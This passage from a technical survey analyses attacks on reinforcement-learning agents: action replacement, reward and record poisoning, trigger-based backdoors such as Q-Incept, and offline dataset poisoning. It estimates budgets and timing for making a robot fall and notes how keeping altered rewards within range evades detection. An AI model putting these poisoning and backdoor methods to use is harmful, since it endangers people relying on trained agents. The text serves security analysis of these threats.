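Liu and Lai prove that, with probability at least 1 − 4p,

$$\mathrm{Cost}\leq\mathrm{Loss}\leq\frac{H\left(R(T)+2H^2\sqrt{\log(1/p)\,R(T)}\right)}{\Delta_{\min}}+\frac{307\,SAH^4\log(2SAT/p)}{\Delta_{\min}^2}$$

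The first term resembles the bound for the α-portion attack with α = 1/H, plus an allowance for unfavorable random outcomes. The second term comes from having to find the worst action.

R(T) has a stricter meaning in this theorem because the agent's environment changes between episodes as the attacker revises its estimate of which action is worst. R(T) must bound the agent's *dynamic regret*, which compares the agent's performance in each episode with that of the best policy for that episode. Learning algorithms designed for an unchanging environment may not have such a guarantee. For one of them, a Q-learning algorithm called UCB-H, Liu and Lai prove a separate bound that also grows only logarithmically with T.

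### A billion simulated episodes

Liu and Lai tested LCB-H in a simulated ring of ten positions. The agent can stay put or move one or two positions in either direction. Each move works with a probability between 0.5 and 1, and otherwise the agent lands at random on one of the five nearest positions, counting its own. Each reward is 0 or 1, with an average between 0.2 and 0.8 that depends on the position and the action. The target policy is random, except that it never uses the worst action. Episodes last 10 steps, and each run has a billion of them.

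The simulated attacks targeted three efficient learners, UCB-H, UCB-B and UCBVI-CH. Against all three, attack cost and loss grew roughly with the logarithm of T. LCB-H did nearly as well as an α-portion attacker who knew the environment and also used α = 1/H, so not knowing which action is worst made little difference in the simulation. The comparison leaves out another advantage of knowing the environment, which is that a fully informed attacker could have used α = 1.

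Based on where the vertical axes of Liu and Lai's charts end, the attack loss was at most 200 million of the 10 billion steps (2%) for UCB-H, 150 million (1.5%) for UCB-B and 60 million (0.6%) for UCBVI-CH.

The theorem can't explain this result, because at this scale it guarantees nothing. At the last step of an episode, the gap is just a difference between two average rewards, so the minimum gap can't exceed 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. With p = 0.01, the second term of the bound alone is then

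$$\frac{307\times10\times5\times10^4\times\log(10^{14})}{0.6^2}\approx1.37\times10^{10}$$

That is 13.7 billion non-target choices, more than the 10 billion steps in the run. Choosing a larger p doesn't help, since the term is still above 12 billion at p = 0.25, where the theorem's probability of success falls to zero. With a minimum gap of 0.15, the difference between neighbouring reward levels in the simulation, the term is about 220 billion. The bound for UCB-H contains a factor of $H^{10}$, and its largest term is about 45 trillion at a gap of 0.6, even if the unstated constant is only 1.

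The theorem establishes that the share of non-target choices eventually falls to zero. The simulation provides the evidence that an attacker can keep that share low within 10 billion steps. Liu and Lai suggest that sharper statistical inequalities could tighten the bound.

A second test used a 4-by-4 grid with four blocked squares. The best policy uses a special jump that earns extra reward, while the target policy heads for the goal but avoids the jump. The results were similar to those of the first test. Both environments are tiny, but a run on the ring took about 20 hours on one processor core. Neither test included a bad event.

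### From a learned policy to a bad event

A guarantee about event probabilities follows in a few lines from Liu and Lai's definitions, although they prove nothing about these probabilities. Let $p^{\dagger}$ be the event probability when the agent follows the target policy and nobody interferes. Let $M_k$ be the number of non-target choices the agent makes in episode k.

Compare episode k with an imaginary episode in which the agent follows the target policy throughout, with the same starting state and the same luck at every step. The two are identical until the agent's first non-target choice, because the attacker leaves target actions alone. If the agent makes no such choice, the bad event happens in both or in neither. So

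$$P_k(\text{event})\geq p^{\dagger}-P(M_k\geq1)\geq p^{\dagger}-\mathbb{E}[M_k]$$

The last step holds because the probability of at least one non-target choice can't exceed the expected number of them. The attack loss is the sum of the $M_k$, so averaging over K episodes gives

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}P_k(\text{event})\geq p^{\dagger}-\frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Loss}]}{K}$$

For the α-portion attack, the last term is at most $R(T)/(K\alpha\Delta_{\min})$. It shrinks towards zero as the number of episodes grows, and the average event probability then approaches or exceeds $p^{\dagger}$.

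In the ring simulation, the ceilings on the charts correspond to 0.2, 0.15 and 0.06 non-target choices per episode. If the simulation had defined a bad event, its average probability would have been at most 20, 15 or 6 percentage points below its probability under the target policy.

The robot would fall in 45% of episodes under the target policy and in 16% if it learned without interference. If the attacked robot makes an average of 0.2 non-target choices per episode, it falls in at least 25% of episodes, an uplift of at least 9 points. Over a long enough run, the guaranteed uplift approaches 29 points. The guarantee is useful to the attacker only if the target policy makes the event likely.

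### Teaching compared with direct sabotage

The theorems bound the number of replacements the attacker would make without a limit, but a budget ends the attack once it is used up. If the expected number of replacements is at most 2,000, an attacker with a budget of 20,000 runs out no more than 10% of the time. With a budget of 500, it may run out before the agent has learned much. A limit per episode can be a problem even when the total budget is large, because a new learner deviates from the attacker's policy on most steps and needs the most correction in its first episodes.

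The attacker could instead use the same swaps to cause falls directly. With a fixed policy, one swap at the stairs raises the probability of a fall from 16% to 91.6%. By making one swap in each of 2,000 episodes, the attacker causes about 1,510 extra falls, however long the robot runs.

Suppose that the same 2,000 replacements are enough to teach the robot to go west, and that it makes 2,000 non-target choices in total. The inequality above then guarantees at least 0.29K − 2,000 extra falls over K episodes.

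| Episodes | Extra falls from sabotage | Guaranteed extra falls from teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1,510 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 1,510 | 900 |
| 20,000 | 1,510 | 3,800 |
| 100,000 | 1,510 | 27,000 |

Sabotage is better for an attacker who wants a fall soon or needs only one, but teaching is better over a long run. The guarantee for teaching overtakes sabotage after about 12,000 episodes.

The guarantee is also too conservative at the stairs. The attacker punishes a non-target choice by pushing the robot south, so teaching causes falls too. But if the lowest-value action sent the robot into the cupboard, each punishment would prevent a fall, which would put the attacker at a disadvantage at first.

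Sabotaging a robot that is still learning also changes what it learns. In the earlier example, three falls labelled "east" were enough to make the robot prefer the long way north, where it falls only 1% of the time. An attacker who wants the robot to fall therefore has to consider what the robot learns from each fall.

### When the budget runs out

After the attacker's last replacement, the robot collects accurate experience again. How quickly it recovers depends on which of its beliefs are false.

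After an exchange attack, the robot's estimate for west is 0.8 and it goes west on nearly every visit, so it corrects the mistake quickly. With the earlier learning rate of 0.125, and if every result equals the average, the estimate drops below 0.6 after nine visits and the robot switches to north.

After an α-portion attack with α = 1, the robot's estimate for west is accurate, but it wrongly estimates east at 0.05 and so rarely tries it. If the robot has stopped exploring, it never corrects this error. Seven clean tries would raise the estimate above 0.5. A robot that explores 10% of the time picks east at random on only 2.5% of its visits, so seven tries take about 280 visits. If the robot instead weights all its past results equally, and 1,000 of them were punishments, it needs 1,500 clean tries, or about 60,000 visits.

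The closest experimental evidence comes from an attack on rewards. In *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Singh (2023) capped the total change the attacker could make to rewards and kept training the agent after the attacker reached the cap. Their *adaptive target attack* reduces the reward for an action in proportion to its distance from the target action. Like the α-portion attack, it doesn't interfere when the agent chooses the target action.

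They compared it with a *greedy* attack that also adds a bonus to the target action and spends part of its budget at every step. In MountainCar, a game in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill, the largest budget they tested lasted for only the first tenth of training.

Under the adaptive attack, the agent's actions quickly moved towards the target and stayed close to it for a long time. Late in training they began to drift away slowly, but they remained closer to the target than an unattacked agent's actions. Under the greedy attack, the agent's actions drifted away much sooner and faster, and in some cases ended up further from the target than without any attack. Xu and Singh attribute this to the greedy attacker running out of budget early, and to the clean rewards that follow, which contradict what the agent learned about the actions it is now taking.

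This supports the idea that lessons about avoided actions last longer, but it doesn't show how long they last after actions are replaced. The agents were neural networks trained for 240,000 steps in MountainCar and 600,000 in HalfCheetah, the simulated running robot. The drift had already begun when training ended, so a longer run might have erased the lesson. The budget also measured the total change in reward, which doesn't convert directly into a number of replacements.

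An attacker with a limited budget has a clear reason to make it last until training ends, because if the owner then freezes the policy, the agent never unlearns what the attack taught it.

### Continuous actions

Liu and Lai's proofs cover environments with finitely many states and actions. An agent driving a car can choose any steering angle, so an attacker can't try every angle to find the worst one.

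In Luo and colleagues' white-box *oracle attack*, the attacker lets through any action within the accepted distance of the target and replaces all others with the worst action, as the α-portion attack does with α = 1. The feasibility condition is similar, but it applies to the best policy within the accepted range. A wider range may increase the gap and is easier for the agent to find by chance, so it can reduce the budget the attacker needs to teach the agent.

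The attacker may also do better by delaying the attack. In an undisturbed environment, nearby actions usually have similar values, so the agent can move gradually towards a good region. The oracle attack makes action values drop sharply at the edge of the accepted range, so an agent that has never chosen an action inside the range can't tell when it is close. Luo and colleagues therefore leave a number of episodes at the start free of attacks, which helps most when the accepted range is small.

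Their black-box attack, *LCBT*, uses a tree to search for the worst action. For a steering angle, the tree might start by dividing the range into left and right halves. Each part is represented by one action, and the attacker keeps a lower confidence bound on that action's value. When the agent chooses an action outside the accepted range, the attacker follows the lowest bounds down to the end of a branch and sends the action found there. Once it has tried a part often enough, it splits that part in two, so the tree becomes most detailed around the worst actions. The attacker also divides the states into M regions.

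The cost of LCBT is at most of the order of

$$R(T)+MH^3K^{E}\log(MT)$$

where E is between 0 and 1. The second term, the price of finding bad actions, now grows with a power of the number of episodes instead of a logarithm. As with LCB-H, the bound may say little about runs of a practical length. With 100 regions, 10 steps per episode, a million episodes and E = 0.5, this term is about 2 billion if the hidden constant is 1, but the run has only 10 million steps.

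Luo and colleagues also tested their attacks on three deep-learning algorithms, DDPG, PPO and TD3, and report that the attacks worked well. The theorem assumes that the agent's regret grows more slowly than T, which nobody has proved for these algorithms in general, so the evidence that the attacks work on them is only experimental.

The link to the bad event is also weaker here, because one steering angle within the accepted range may clear a parked car while another clips it. The inequality still holds if $p^{\dagger}$ is the lowest event probability of any policy within the range, so an attacker who wants to cause the event needs a range in which every policy makes it likely.

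### Several learners

When several agents learn together, each agent's reward can depend on what the others do. *Efficient Adversarial Attacks on Online Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* studies an attacker who can override any agent's action and wants all the agents to learn a target policy. The attack cost counts every agent whose action the attacker changes, so overriding three agents in one step adds three.

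Learning algorithms for groups of agents search for an *equilibrium*, a combination of policies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. A group can have several equilibria, and the agents may settle on one that the attacker doesn't want. Making the target policy best for each agent separately is therefore not enough. The attacker has to make the target policy an equilibrium and also ensure that no very different combination comes close to being one, including combinations in which the agents coordinate through a shared random signal.

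The attacker also has less precise control. A replacement that lowers one agent's reward may raise another's, and if two agents have directly opposed interests, no replacement can lower both their rewards at once. In some games, even an attacker who knows the environment fully cannot succeed with few replacements by following a fixed rule for each situation. The paper gives conditions under which replacing actions is enough, and shows that an attacker who can also change rewards does not face the same limits.

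Where replacing actions does work, the budget an attacker needs can rise steeply with the number of agents. Luo and colleagues list the bound for the white-box attack on m agents as proportional to $m^3R(T)$. By that formula, the bound for ten agents is 1,000 times the bound for one agent with the same regret, $R(T)$, although the real increase may be smaller.

### Deep learners that adjust their policy directly

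Many deep-learning agents use *policy-gradient* methods instead of choosing actions by comparing estimated values. These methods collect a batch of experience, adjust the policy to make well-rewarded actions more likely, and then collect a new batch. Sun and colleagues designed an attack called *VA2C-P* for these methods. The attacker can corrupt at most C of the K batches, and can change each one only by a limited amount.

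To decide when to attack, the attacker keeps a copy of the agent's policy, or an imitation if it can't see the original. For each batch, it computes how the policy would change with clean and with corrupted data. The more the two results differ, the more vulnerable the agent is at that moment. The attacker corrupts a batch if this difference ranks high enough among those it has seen so far, given how much of its budget remains. To decide how to attack, it looks for the change that brings the next policy closest to the target policy. It doesn't plan for later batches, because their contents depend on what the agent learns from this one.

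The attacker needs to know which learning algorithm the agent uses, but it doesn't need to know the environment. LCB-H works without knowledge of the algorithm.

In experiments that aimed to reduce the agent's reward, corrupting the vulnerable batches almost always reduced it more than corrupting random batches by the same method. Timing can therefore matter in training as well as in attacks on a fixed policy, although here it depends on how easily the agent's policy changes. Random changes to rewards sometimes even helped the agent learn.

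Sun and colleagues also taught agents a target policy of always going right in two simulated tasks, Lunar Lander and CartPole, which involves balancing a pole on a cart. The attack succeeded whether it changed the recorded states, actions or rewards. They reported the share of actions that matched the target, not the number of crashes.

These tests corrupted the agent's records after each batch, not its actions before the environment received them. The record of a single step can be the same either way. But an attacker who edits the log can see the whole batch, including the reward and next state that followed each action, before choosing which records to change. An attacker who replaces actions as they happen has to choose without that information. The tests therefore show that policy-gradient agents can learn a target policy from mislabelled actions, but they probably make the attack look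 easier than it would be in real time.

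## What replacing actions cannot teach, and what altering rewards or records adds

The α-portion attack can teach an agent any policy that never uses the worst available action. This restriction matters to an attacker who wants a crash, because the action that causes the crash is often the worst one. Every target policy in Liu and Lai's main experiment satisfied this condition, so any claim about targets that violate it is deduced from the condition rather than measured.

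### Why the worst action stays the worst

The agent sees the target action's true value. Assuming the agent follows the target policy afterwards, any other choice appears to be worth an average of the true values of the actions the attacker sends in its place. When the target action has the lowest true value, no such average can be lower. The attacker's best option is then to send the target action every time, which makes all the choices look equally good and gives the agent no reason to settle on the target.

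Suppose the robot at the stairs can only go east, worth 0.8, or west, worth 0.5. When it chooses east, the attacker can send east, west or a random mix of the two, so east always appears to be worth at least 0.5. The attacker can't teach the robot to prefer west. West was an easy target earlier only because the attacker could punish every other choice by sending south.

The same argument applies to any environment with two actions in every state. The target action must be better than its only alternative, so it must be optimal in every state at the last step of the episode. It must then also be optimal at the step before, because the target policy is optimal afterwards, and so on back to the start. The optimal policy is therefore the only one that satisfies the condition, and an efficient learner would find it without an attack.

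Extra actions relax the condition quickly in a single state, but less so over a whole policy. With A actions, S states and H steps, and no ties, the condition rules out one action for each combination of state and step. The share of policies that satisfy it is

$$\left(\frac{A-1}{A}\right)^{SH}$$

In Liu and Lai's ring, with five actions, ten positions and ten steps, the probability that a random policy meets the condition in every state is 0.8 to the power of 100, or about one in five billion. The attacker can repair such a policy by picking a different action in the states where it fails, which barely affects the attacker's goal unless those are the states where the crash is supposed to happen.

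### What the condition means for a crash

At the edge of the stairs, the attacker can teach the robot to go west but not south, because south is the worst action.

Whether an action counts as the worst depends on its reward, not its danger. A fall and a trip into the cupboard both give the robot zero reward. Suppose the cupboard were beside the stairs and a move into it always worked. That move would be worth exactly 0, and south would be worth slightly more, because the robot sometimes slips and still reaches the dock. The attacker could then teach the robot to go south by replacing its other choices with the move into the cupboard. However, the minimum gap would be 0.05 instead of 0.45, which would raise the earlier bound from 2,000 replacements to 18,000.

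Now suppose the owner deducts 1 for every fall. South is then worth at most −0.8 and the cupboard is still worth 0, so south is again the worst action and the attacker can't teach it. A heavy penalty for a bad event therefore keeps the agent from learning the final move that causes it, as long as no other available action is worse.

The attacker may still be able to teach riskier choices earlier in the episode, but it needs a worse alternative at every step along the way. Once the robot has learned to go west at the edge, arriving there is worth only 0.5. If every other move on the previous square leads to a route worth 0.6 or more, stepping towards the edge is the worst move on that square, and the attacker can't teach it. If one of those moves leads to a dead end worth 0.2, the attacker can. Similarly, an attacker might teach a driving agent to follow too closely if some available action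 was worse, but not to steer into a wall if no available action was worse.

These limits apply only to teaching, not to sending south directly when the robot reaches the stairs.

### Altering the reward as well

In *Understanding the Limits of Poisoning Attacks in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2022) study an attacker who can replace the agent's action before it reaches the environment, change the reward before it reaches the agent, or do both. The attack succeeds if, in every state and at every step, the target policy looks strictly better to the agent than any policy that departs from it.

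They find that the results depend heavily on whether rewards are *bounded*, meaning that the attacker must report a reward between 0 and 1, like the real rewards, rather than any number. They also require the attacker to leave both the action and the reward unchanged whenever the agent chooses the target action.

Their example has two states, which can be thought of as two rooms. The agent can stay where it is or switch rooms, and an episode lasts two steps. The average rewards are:

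| Room | Stay | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| Room 2 | 0.6 | 1 |

The attacker wants the agent to always stay. From room 1, staying twice earns 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The attacker has to make this look better than switching to room 2 and staying there, which really earns 1 + 0.6 = 1.6.

An attacker who can only change rewards can report a reward of 0 for the switch to room 2. But staying is the target action in room 2, so the attacker has to let the agent collect the reward of 0.6 there. Switching to room 2 therefore still looks better than staying in the original room, by at least 0.1.

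An attacker who can only replace actions can change the agent's switch to a stay. The agent then remains in room 1 and earns 0.5, the same as if it had chosen to stay, so the two choices tie. Letting the switch through would only make switching look better. This is a case of the two-action limit, because staying is the worse choice in both rooms.

An attacker that can both replace actions and change rewards sends "stay" whenever the agent chooses to switch, and reports a reward of 0. Switching then appears to earn 0 + 0.25 = 0.25, which is less than the 0.5 from staying. Replacing the action keeps the agent in room 1, and changing the reward breaks the tie between switching and staying.

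Rangi and colleagues prove that when rewards are bounded, attacks through actions alone, or through rewards alone, cannot reach some targets in some environments. This result is narrower than their summary, in which they call such attacks "infeasible", and it is compatible with the success of Liu and Lai, whose attacks work on targets that satisfy their condition.

The combined attack works in any environment where the target action always has an average reward above 0. Every choice sends the agent to the same next state with the same probabilities, so the only difference between the choices is the missing reward. The attacker doesn't need to know or learn anything about the environment. For a learner whose regret over K episodes grows in proportion to the square root of K, Rangi and colleagues prove that the number of replaced actions is at most of the order of

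$$\frac{\sqrt{K}\,H^{c}}{\min_{h,s}\mu\left(s,\pi_h^{\dagger}(s)\right)}$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here μ is the average reward of the target action and c, which is at least 1, describes how the learner's regret depends on the length of an episode. The total change to the rewards has the same limit, because no single change can exceed 1. In the two-room example the smallest μ is 0.25, so a learner with a regret of 1,000 makes at most 4,000 non-target choices. They also argue that no attack can do better in general than the square root, since at least one efficient learning algorithm withstands any attack whose cost grows more slowly.

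This attack gives an attacker who wants a bad event an advantage that the theorem doesn't cover, because the environment receives the target action at every step from the first episode, whatever the agent chooses. The event is therefore as likely as it would be under the target policy, and the agent's learning only reduces the number of replacements the attacker has to make. The α-portion attack's guarantee, by contrast, becomes useful only after many episodes.

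The robot vacuum doesn't meet the requirement for a positive reward on most steps. It earns nothing until it docks, so the attacker has no reward to take away and the attack ends in a tie. Falls cause a related difficulty. Suppose the reward scale gives 0 for a fall and 0.5 for any ordinary move. Going south ends in a fall nine times out of ten, so its average reward is 0.05. The attacker can teach it, which replacement alone couldn't do, but the bound allows for 20 non-target choices per unit of regret. If going south always caused a fall, its average reward would already be the lowest possible, and the attacker couldn't make any other choice look worse.

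### Rewards without a floor

With unbounded rewards, the attacker doesn't need to replace actions. In the two-room example, it only has to report a reward below −0.1 for the switch, because the 0.6 from room 2 then brings the total to less than 0.5. An attacker that doesn't know the environment can report a number so low that no later rewards could make up for it. Rangi and colleagues' formula subtracts the largest average reward that the agent could earn on each remaining step, using cautious estimates that the attacker updates as it watches. If those estimates were exact, the formula would give slightly less than −0.5 for the switch. The total change to the rewards again grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes.

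If an environment's rewards run from 0 to 1, a simple range check would catch a reward of −0.5. It is therefore more realistic to assume that an attacker who wants to avoid notice keeps altered rewards within the environment's range.

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) determines exactly when attacks on rewards alone can succeed in *linear MDPs*, environments in which the rewards and transition probabilities are linear functions of a list of features. Environments with a finite table of states and actions are a special case. The method searches for altered rewards that leave the target action's own rewards unchanged and make that action beat every alternative by the largest possible margin in the states that the target policy visits. If the largest margin is above 0, the attacker can teach the target policy with total changes to the rewards that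 grow more slowly than the number of episodes. If it is 0 or less, no such attack exists. For Rangi and colleagues' two rooms, the margin is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1.

They tested the prediction on three simulated control tasks, after training a neural network to produce an approximate linear description of each. Attacks succeeded in 97% to 100% of the cases the method labelled vulnerable and failed in 88% to 95% of those it labelled robust. However, the labels apply to the learned descriptions, not the tasks, and different training runs on the same task could produce different labels, so a "robust" label is weak evidence that the task is safe.

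### Replacing the target action too

The exchange attack's total interference grows in proportion to the length of training. To avoid this, Rangi and colleagues forbid interference with the target action.

Without this rule, replacing actions is enough even with only two actions. The exchange attack, which swaps the two actions, makes "always stay" look like the best policy in the two rooms. An agent that chooses to stay twice actually switches twice and earns 2. An agent that departs from the target policy on the first step appears to earn 1.25 from room 1, or 1.6 from room 2.

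A short calculation suggests that the attacker can do much better by replacing the target action only occasionally. For the robot that can go only east or west, we can treat each visit to the square as a separate decision. The attacker changes all of the robot's east choices to west and 2% of its west choices to east. East now appears to be worth 0.5 and west 0.506, so west is better by 0.006.

Suppose the robot's learning algorithm guarantees a regret of no more than 10,000 over 100 million visits, which is the square root of the number of visits. Each choice of east adds 0.006 to its regret, so the robot can choose east at most about 1.7 million times. The attacker replaces all of those choices and up to 2 million choices of west. The total is at most 3.7 million, or 3.7% of visits. On a longer run, the attacker can lower the 2% and replace an even smaller share of visits.

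The linear growth that Rangi and colleagues describe therefore assumes a fixed rate of interference. An attacker who lowers the rate as the run gets longer can make the total grow more slowly than that, although in this calculation it grows with the ¾ power of the number of visits instead of the square root. The attacker also needs the robot to detect a difference of 0.006, which requires an efficient learner and a lot of experience. With a budget of a few thousand replacements, the two-action limit still holds in practice.

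### Rewriting what the agent did

An attacker with access to the training process can edit the agent's record of its actions after an episode ends, so the environment never receives the false actions.

CartPole offers only two actions, push left and push right, and always pushing right soon drops the pole. Sun and colleagues' attack on recorded data still taught agents to always push right. This seems to conflict with the two-action limit, but the explanation is probably that their attacker was also free to alter records of the target action.

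*Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Rathbun, Oprea and Amato, 2025) uses edited records to plant a backdoor. The agent performs its normal task well, but when it sees a particular pattern, the *trigger*, it takes an action the attacker has chosen. In the paper's image-based tasks, the trigger was a six-pixel-wide checkerboard in the top left corner of the screen. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the agent's recorded observations during training and shows it to the agent again after deployment.

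Some earlier backdoor attacks forced the agent to take the target action during training when the trigger was present. Rathbun and colleagues explain why this fails when rewards are bounded. For example, a starting state might have two actions. The first leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, and the second, the target, ends the episode with no reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first action is worth 99. The attacker can add a bonus of at most 1 to the target action, so its value stays far below 99. Forcing the agent to take the target action more often only gives it more evidence that the action is worse.

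*Adversarial inception* gives the target action credit for what another action achieved. The attacker finds a step where the agent took the good action, adds the trigger to the recorded observation and changes the recorded action to the target. In the agent's records, the target action now leads to the long run of rewards. With the bonus, it appears to be worth 100 when the trigger is present, compared with 99 for the good action.

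The theoretical version of Rathbun and colleagues' attack is a form of action replacement. When the agent sees the trigger and chooses the target action, the environment receives the best action instead. This is the interference that Rangi and colleagues rule out. The attack stays within a limited budget because the trigger appears on only a small share of training steps, a share the attacker sets in advance. Rathbun and colleagues prove that the best policy in the altered environment always takes the target action when the trigger is present, and is the best policy for the original task when the trigger is absent.

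The practical attack, *Q-Incept*, can't change actions during an episode, so it edits the records afterwards:

1. The agent completes an episode without interference.
2. The attacker estimates how much better or worse each action was than the agent's usual behaviour. It does this with its own neural network, trained on the agent's clean experience.
3. It selects a fixed share of the steps, favouring those with especially good or bad actions, and adds the trigger to their observations.
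4. If the action at a selected step was better than usual, the attacker relabels it as the target action. It leaves bad actions under their own names, so that the agent associates them with bad results when the trigger is present.
5. It raises the reward to the highest value seen so far if the recorded action is now the target, and lowers it to the lowest value seen so far if not.
6. It adjusts the reward on the previous step to offset this change, so that the agent's estimates for ordinary states stay roughly correct.
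7. The agent learns from the edited record.

Rathbun and colleagues compared Q-Incept with two earlier attacks under the same limits on rewards. TrojDRL sometimes forces the target action, and SleeperNets changes rewards but not actions. The success rate is how often the agent takes the target action when it sees the trigger, averaged over five training runs.

| Task | Target action | Steps altered | Q-Incept | SleeperNets | TrojDRL |
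|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert | Move right | 0.3% | 100% | 55.6% | 22.5% |
| Frogger | Move down | 0.3% | 100% | 0% | 4.4% |
| Pacman | Do nothing | 0.3% | 100% | 11.3% | 13.5% |
| Breakout | Do nothing | 0.1% | 100% | 100% | 99.3% |
| Robot car | Accelerate | 0.1% | 100% | 87.0% | 54.0% |
| Network defence | Do nothing | 1% | 93.2% | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Motorway merging | Merge right | 10% | 61.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% |

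Much of the attack's success comes from relabelling. In the network-defence task, the same attack without relabelling (step 4) succeeded less than 5% of the time. A better estimate of which actions are good also helps the attacker. In the motorway task, the success rate rose to about 93% when the attacker started with a fully trained network.

The edited records can be a small share of all training records. The Q*bert agent trained for 15 million steps, and the attacker began after the first 6.7%. A rate of 0.3% then amounts to about 42,000 steps, and the attacker changed the action on roughly half of them. The attack still succeeded 98.3% of the time at a tenth of that rate, but only 21.1% of the time at a thirtieth. An attacker with a fixed budget would therefore gain little until it had made a few thousand edits.

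The backdoor was also hard to detect from the agent's ordinary performance. In a separate test on Q*bert, a DQN agent's average score was 13,724 without an attack and 14,092 with 0.5% of steps altered, a difference well within the variation between runs. Q-Incept preserved performance less well on Pacman, where the attacked agent averaged 583 points, against 666 and 671 for the agents attacked with the two earlier methods, although scores varied widely between runs. Comparing the log with the agent's own choices, as Sun and colleagues describe, should in principle expose the relabelled actions, but it requires a copy of those choices that the attacker can't edit.

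An agent can take the target action without causing a bad event. Doing nothing for a moment in Breakout is often harmless, and Rathbun and colleagues suggest this is why every attack worked there. In the motorway task, merging right can cause a collision, but they report no collision probability. The attacker has to choose the right moment to show the trigger, as when replacing an action, but no longer needs access to the agent's commands.

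### Edited datasets

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a stored dataset without acting in the environment during training. An attacker who edits the dataset has plenty of time to choose which actions to change, but the dataset may not include rewards. Recordings of human drivers, for example, typically contain what the driver could see and what the driver did, but no rewards.

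He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Free Action Poisoning in Offline RL via Conditional Shapley Value Estimation*, propose a way to find the important actions in such data. The attacker first trains a scoring function on a small set of expert demonstrations to tell expert actions from others. The attacker then uses the scores in place of rewards to estimate how much each step contributed to an episode.

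For this they use the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The contribution of step i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|C|!\,(|N|-|C|-1)!}{|N|!}\left[v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C)\right]$$

where N is the set of all steps in the episode and v(C) is the total score one would expect from knowing only the steps in C. The formula averages how much the expected score changes when step i joins each possible group of other steps. If an episode succeeds only when two particular steps both go right, each gets half the credit. A separate neural network then generates replacements for the actions with the highest values.

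The table gives the trained agent's score on three simulated walking and running robots, with clean data and after three versions of the attack. The versions differ in how the attacker chose which actions to change. The advantage method chooses actions that did better than average, so it needs the rewards to identify them.

| Robot | Learning method | Clean data | Random choice | Advantage | Shapley |
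|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | BCQ | 86.7 | 24.8 | 24.8 | 23.2 |
| HalfCheetah | CQL | 92.8 | 43.4 | 17.4 | 18.7 |
| Hopper | CQL | 106.8 | 31.5 | 26.5 | 23.4 |
| Hopper | IQL | 97.4 | 32.3 | 25.3 | 24.2 |
| Walker2d | IQL | 109.9 | 62.4 | 27.1 | 25.7 |
| Walker2d | DT | 107.7 | 53.7 | 29.7 | 27.6 |

Even changing randomly chosen actions did severe damage. Choosing them carefully added a lot of damage for Walker2d but almost none for HalfCheetah with BCQ. The Shapley method was at most about three points better than the advantage method and slightly worse in one case, and these differences are smaller than the reported variation between runs. The table suggests that an attacker without rewards can do about as much damage as one who has them. It gives weaker support to He and colleagues' claim that their method outperforms the alternatives. They don't report what share of the actions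 they changed, so their results are of little use for estimating the budget an attacker would need. They also measured only the agent's score.

An attacker can plant a trigger in a dataset without changing any actions. In *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025) attacked *behavioural cloning*, in which a policy learns to imitate recorded demonstrations. Their demonstrations came from a trained agent playing a car-racing game. They added a red square, three pixels wide, to some images in which the agent was accelerating, and left the recorded actions unchanged. The policy learned to associate the square with accelerating.

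Marking 5% of the acceleration images with a square, or 2.31% of the whole dataset, made the policy accelerate in 96% of images with the square, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. The poisoned policy's average reward in normal driving was 839, against 841 for the clean policy, so an ordinary test of its driving would not have revealed the attack.

Kalra and colleagues then limited the attacker to showing the trigger 100 times per episode. Since the policy nearly always responds by accelerating, this is close to an action-replacement attack with a budget of 100 and one possible replacement. They compared random timing with a rule that shows the trigger only when the policy is almost certain to take an action other than accelerating.

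| Trigger | No attack | Random timing | Chosen timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | 833 | 795 | −4,732 |
| Patch of random noise | 858 | 842 | 577 |

Timing clearly mattered, but the comparison exaggerates its effect. Acceleration made up about 46% of the demonstrations, so many of the random triggers probably appeared when the policy was about to accelerate anyway and changed nothing. The chosen triggers never appeared at such moments. A fairer baseline would choose randomly among the moments when the policy was about to do something else.

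None of Kalra et al., He et al. and Rathbun et al. measured the probability of a bad event, and it can't be inferred from the racing rewards. The average reward of −4,732 has a standard error of 1,179 over 100 episodes, which implies a standard deviation of nearly 12,000. That average could come from moderate trouble in most episodes or from disaster in a few, and the probability of a bad event would be very different in the two cases.

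## Measuring how much an attack raises the event probability

To measure an attack's uplift, an experimenter runs a policy many times with the attack and many times without it. The uplift is the share of episodes in which the bad event happens with the attack, minus the share without it. The two groups of episodes are the *arms* of the experiment, and they need the same policy, starting conditions and time limit.

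The experimenter has to define the event before watching the attacked robot. Otherwise, they could choose the definition that makes the attack look strongest, for example by deciding that touching the banister counts as a collision. The attack also has to be final before the count begins. If an experimenter tests ten versions of an attack in separate experiments and none has any effect, there is still a 22% chance that at least one appears to raise the event probability significantly at the usual 5% level. Testing that version again on new episodes would usually show that the result was due to chance.

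### How many episodes are enough

If the event probability is $p_0$ without the attack and $p_1$ with it, the number of episodes needed in each arm is roughly

$$n=\frac{(z_1+z_2)^2\left[p_0(1-p_0)+p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

Here $z_1$ is 1.96 for a two-sided significance level of 5%, which means a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none. $z_2$ is 0.84 for 80% *power*, which means an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing an event probability of 1% from one of 3% takes 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 770 episodes in each arm.

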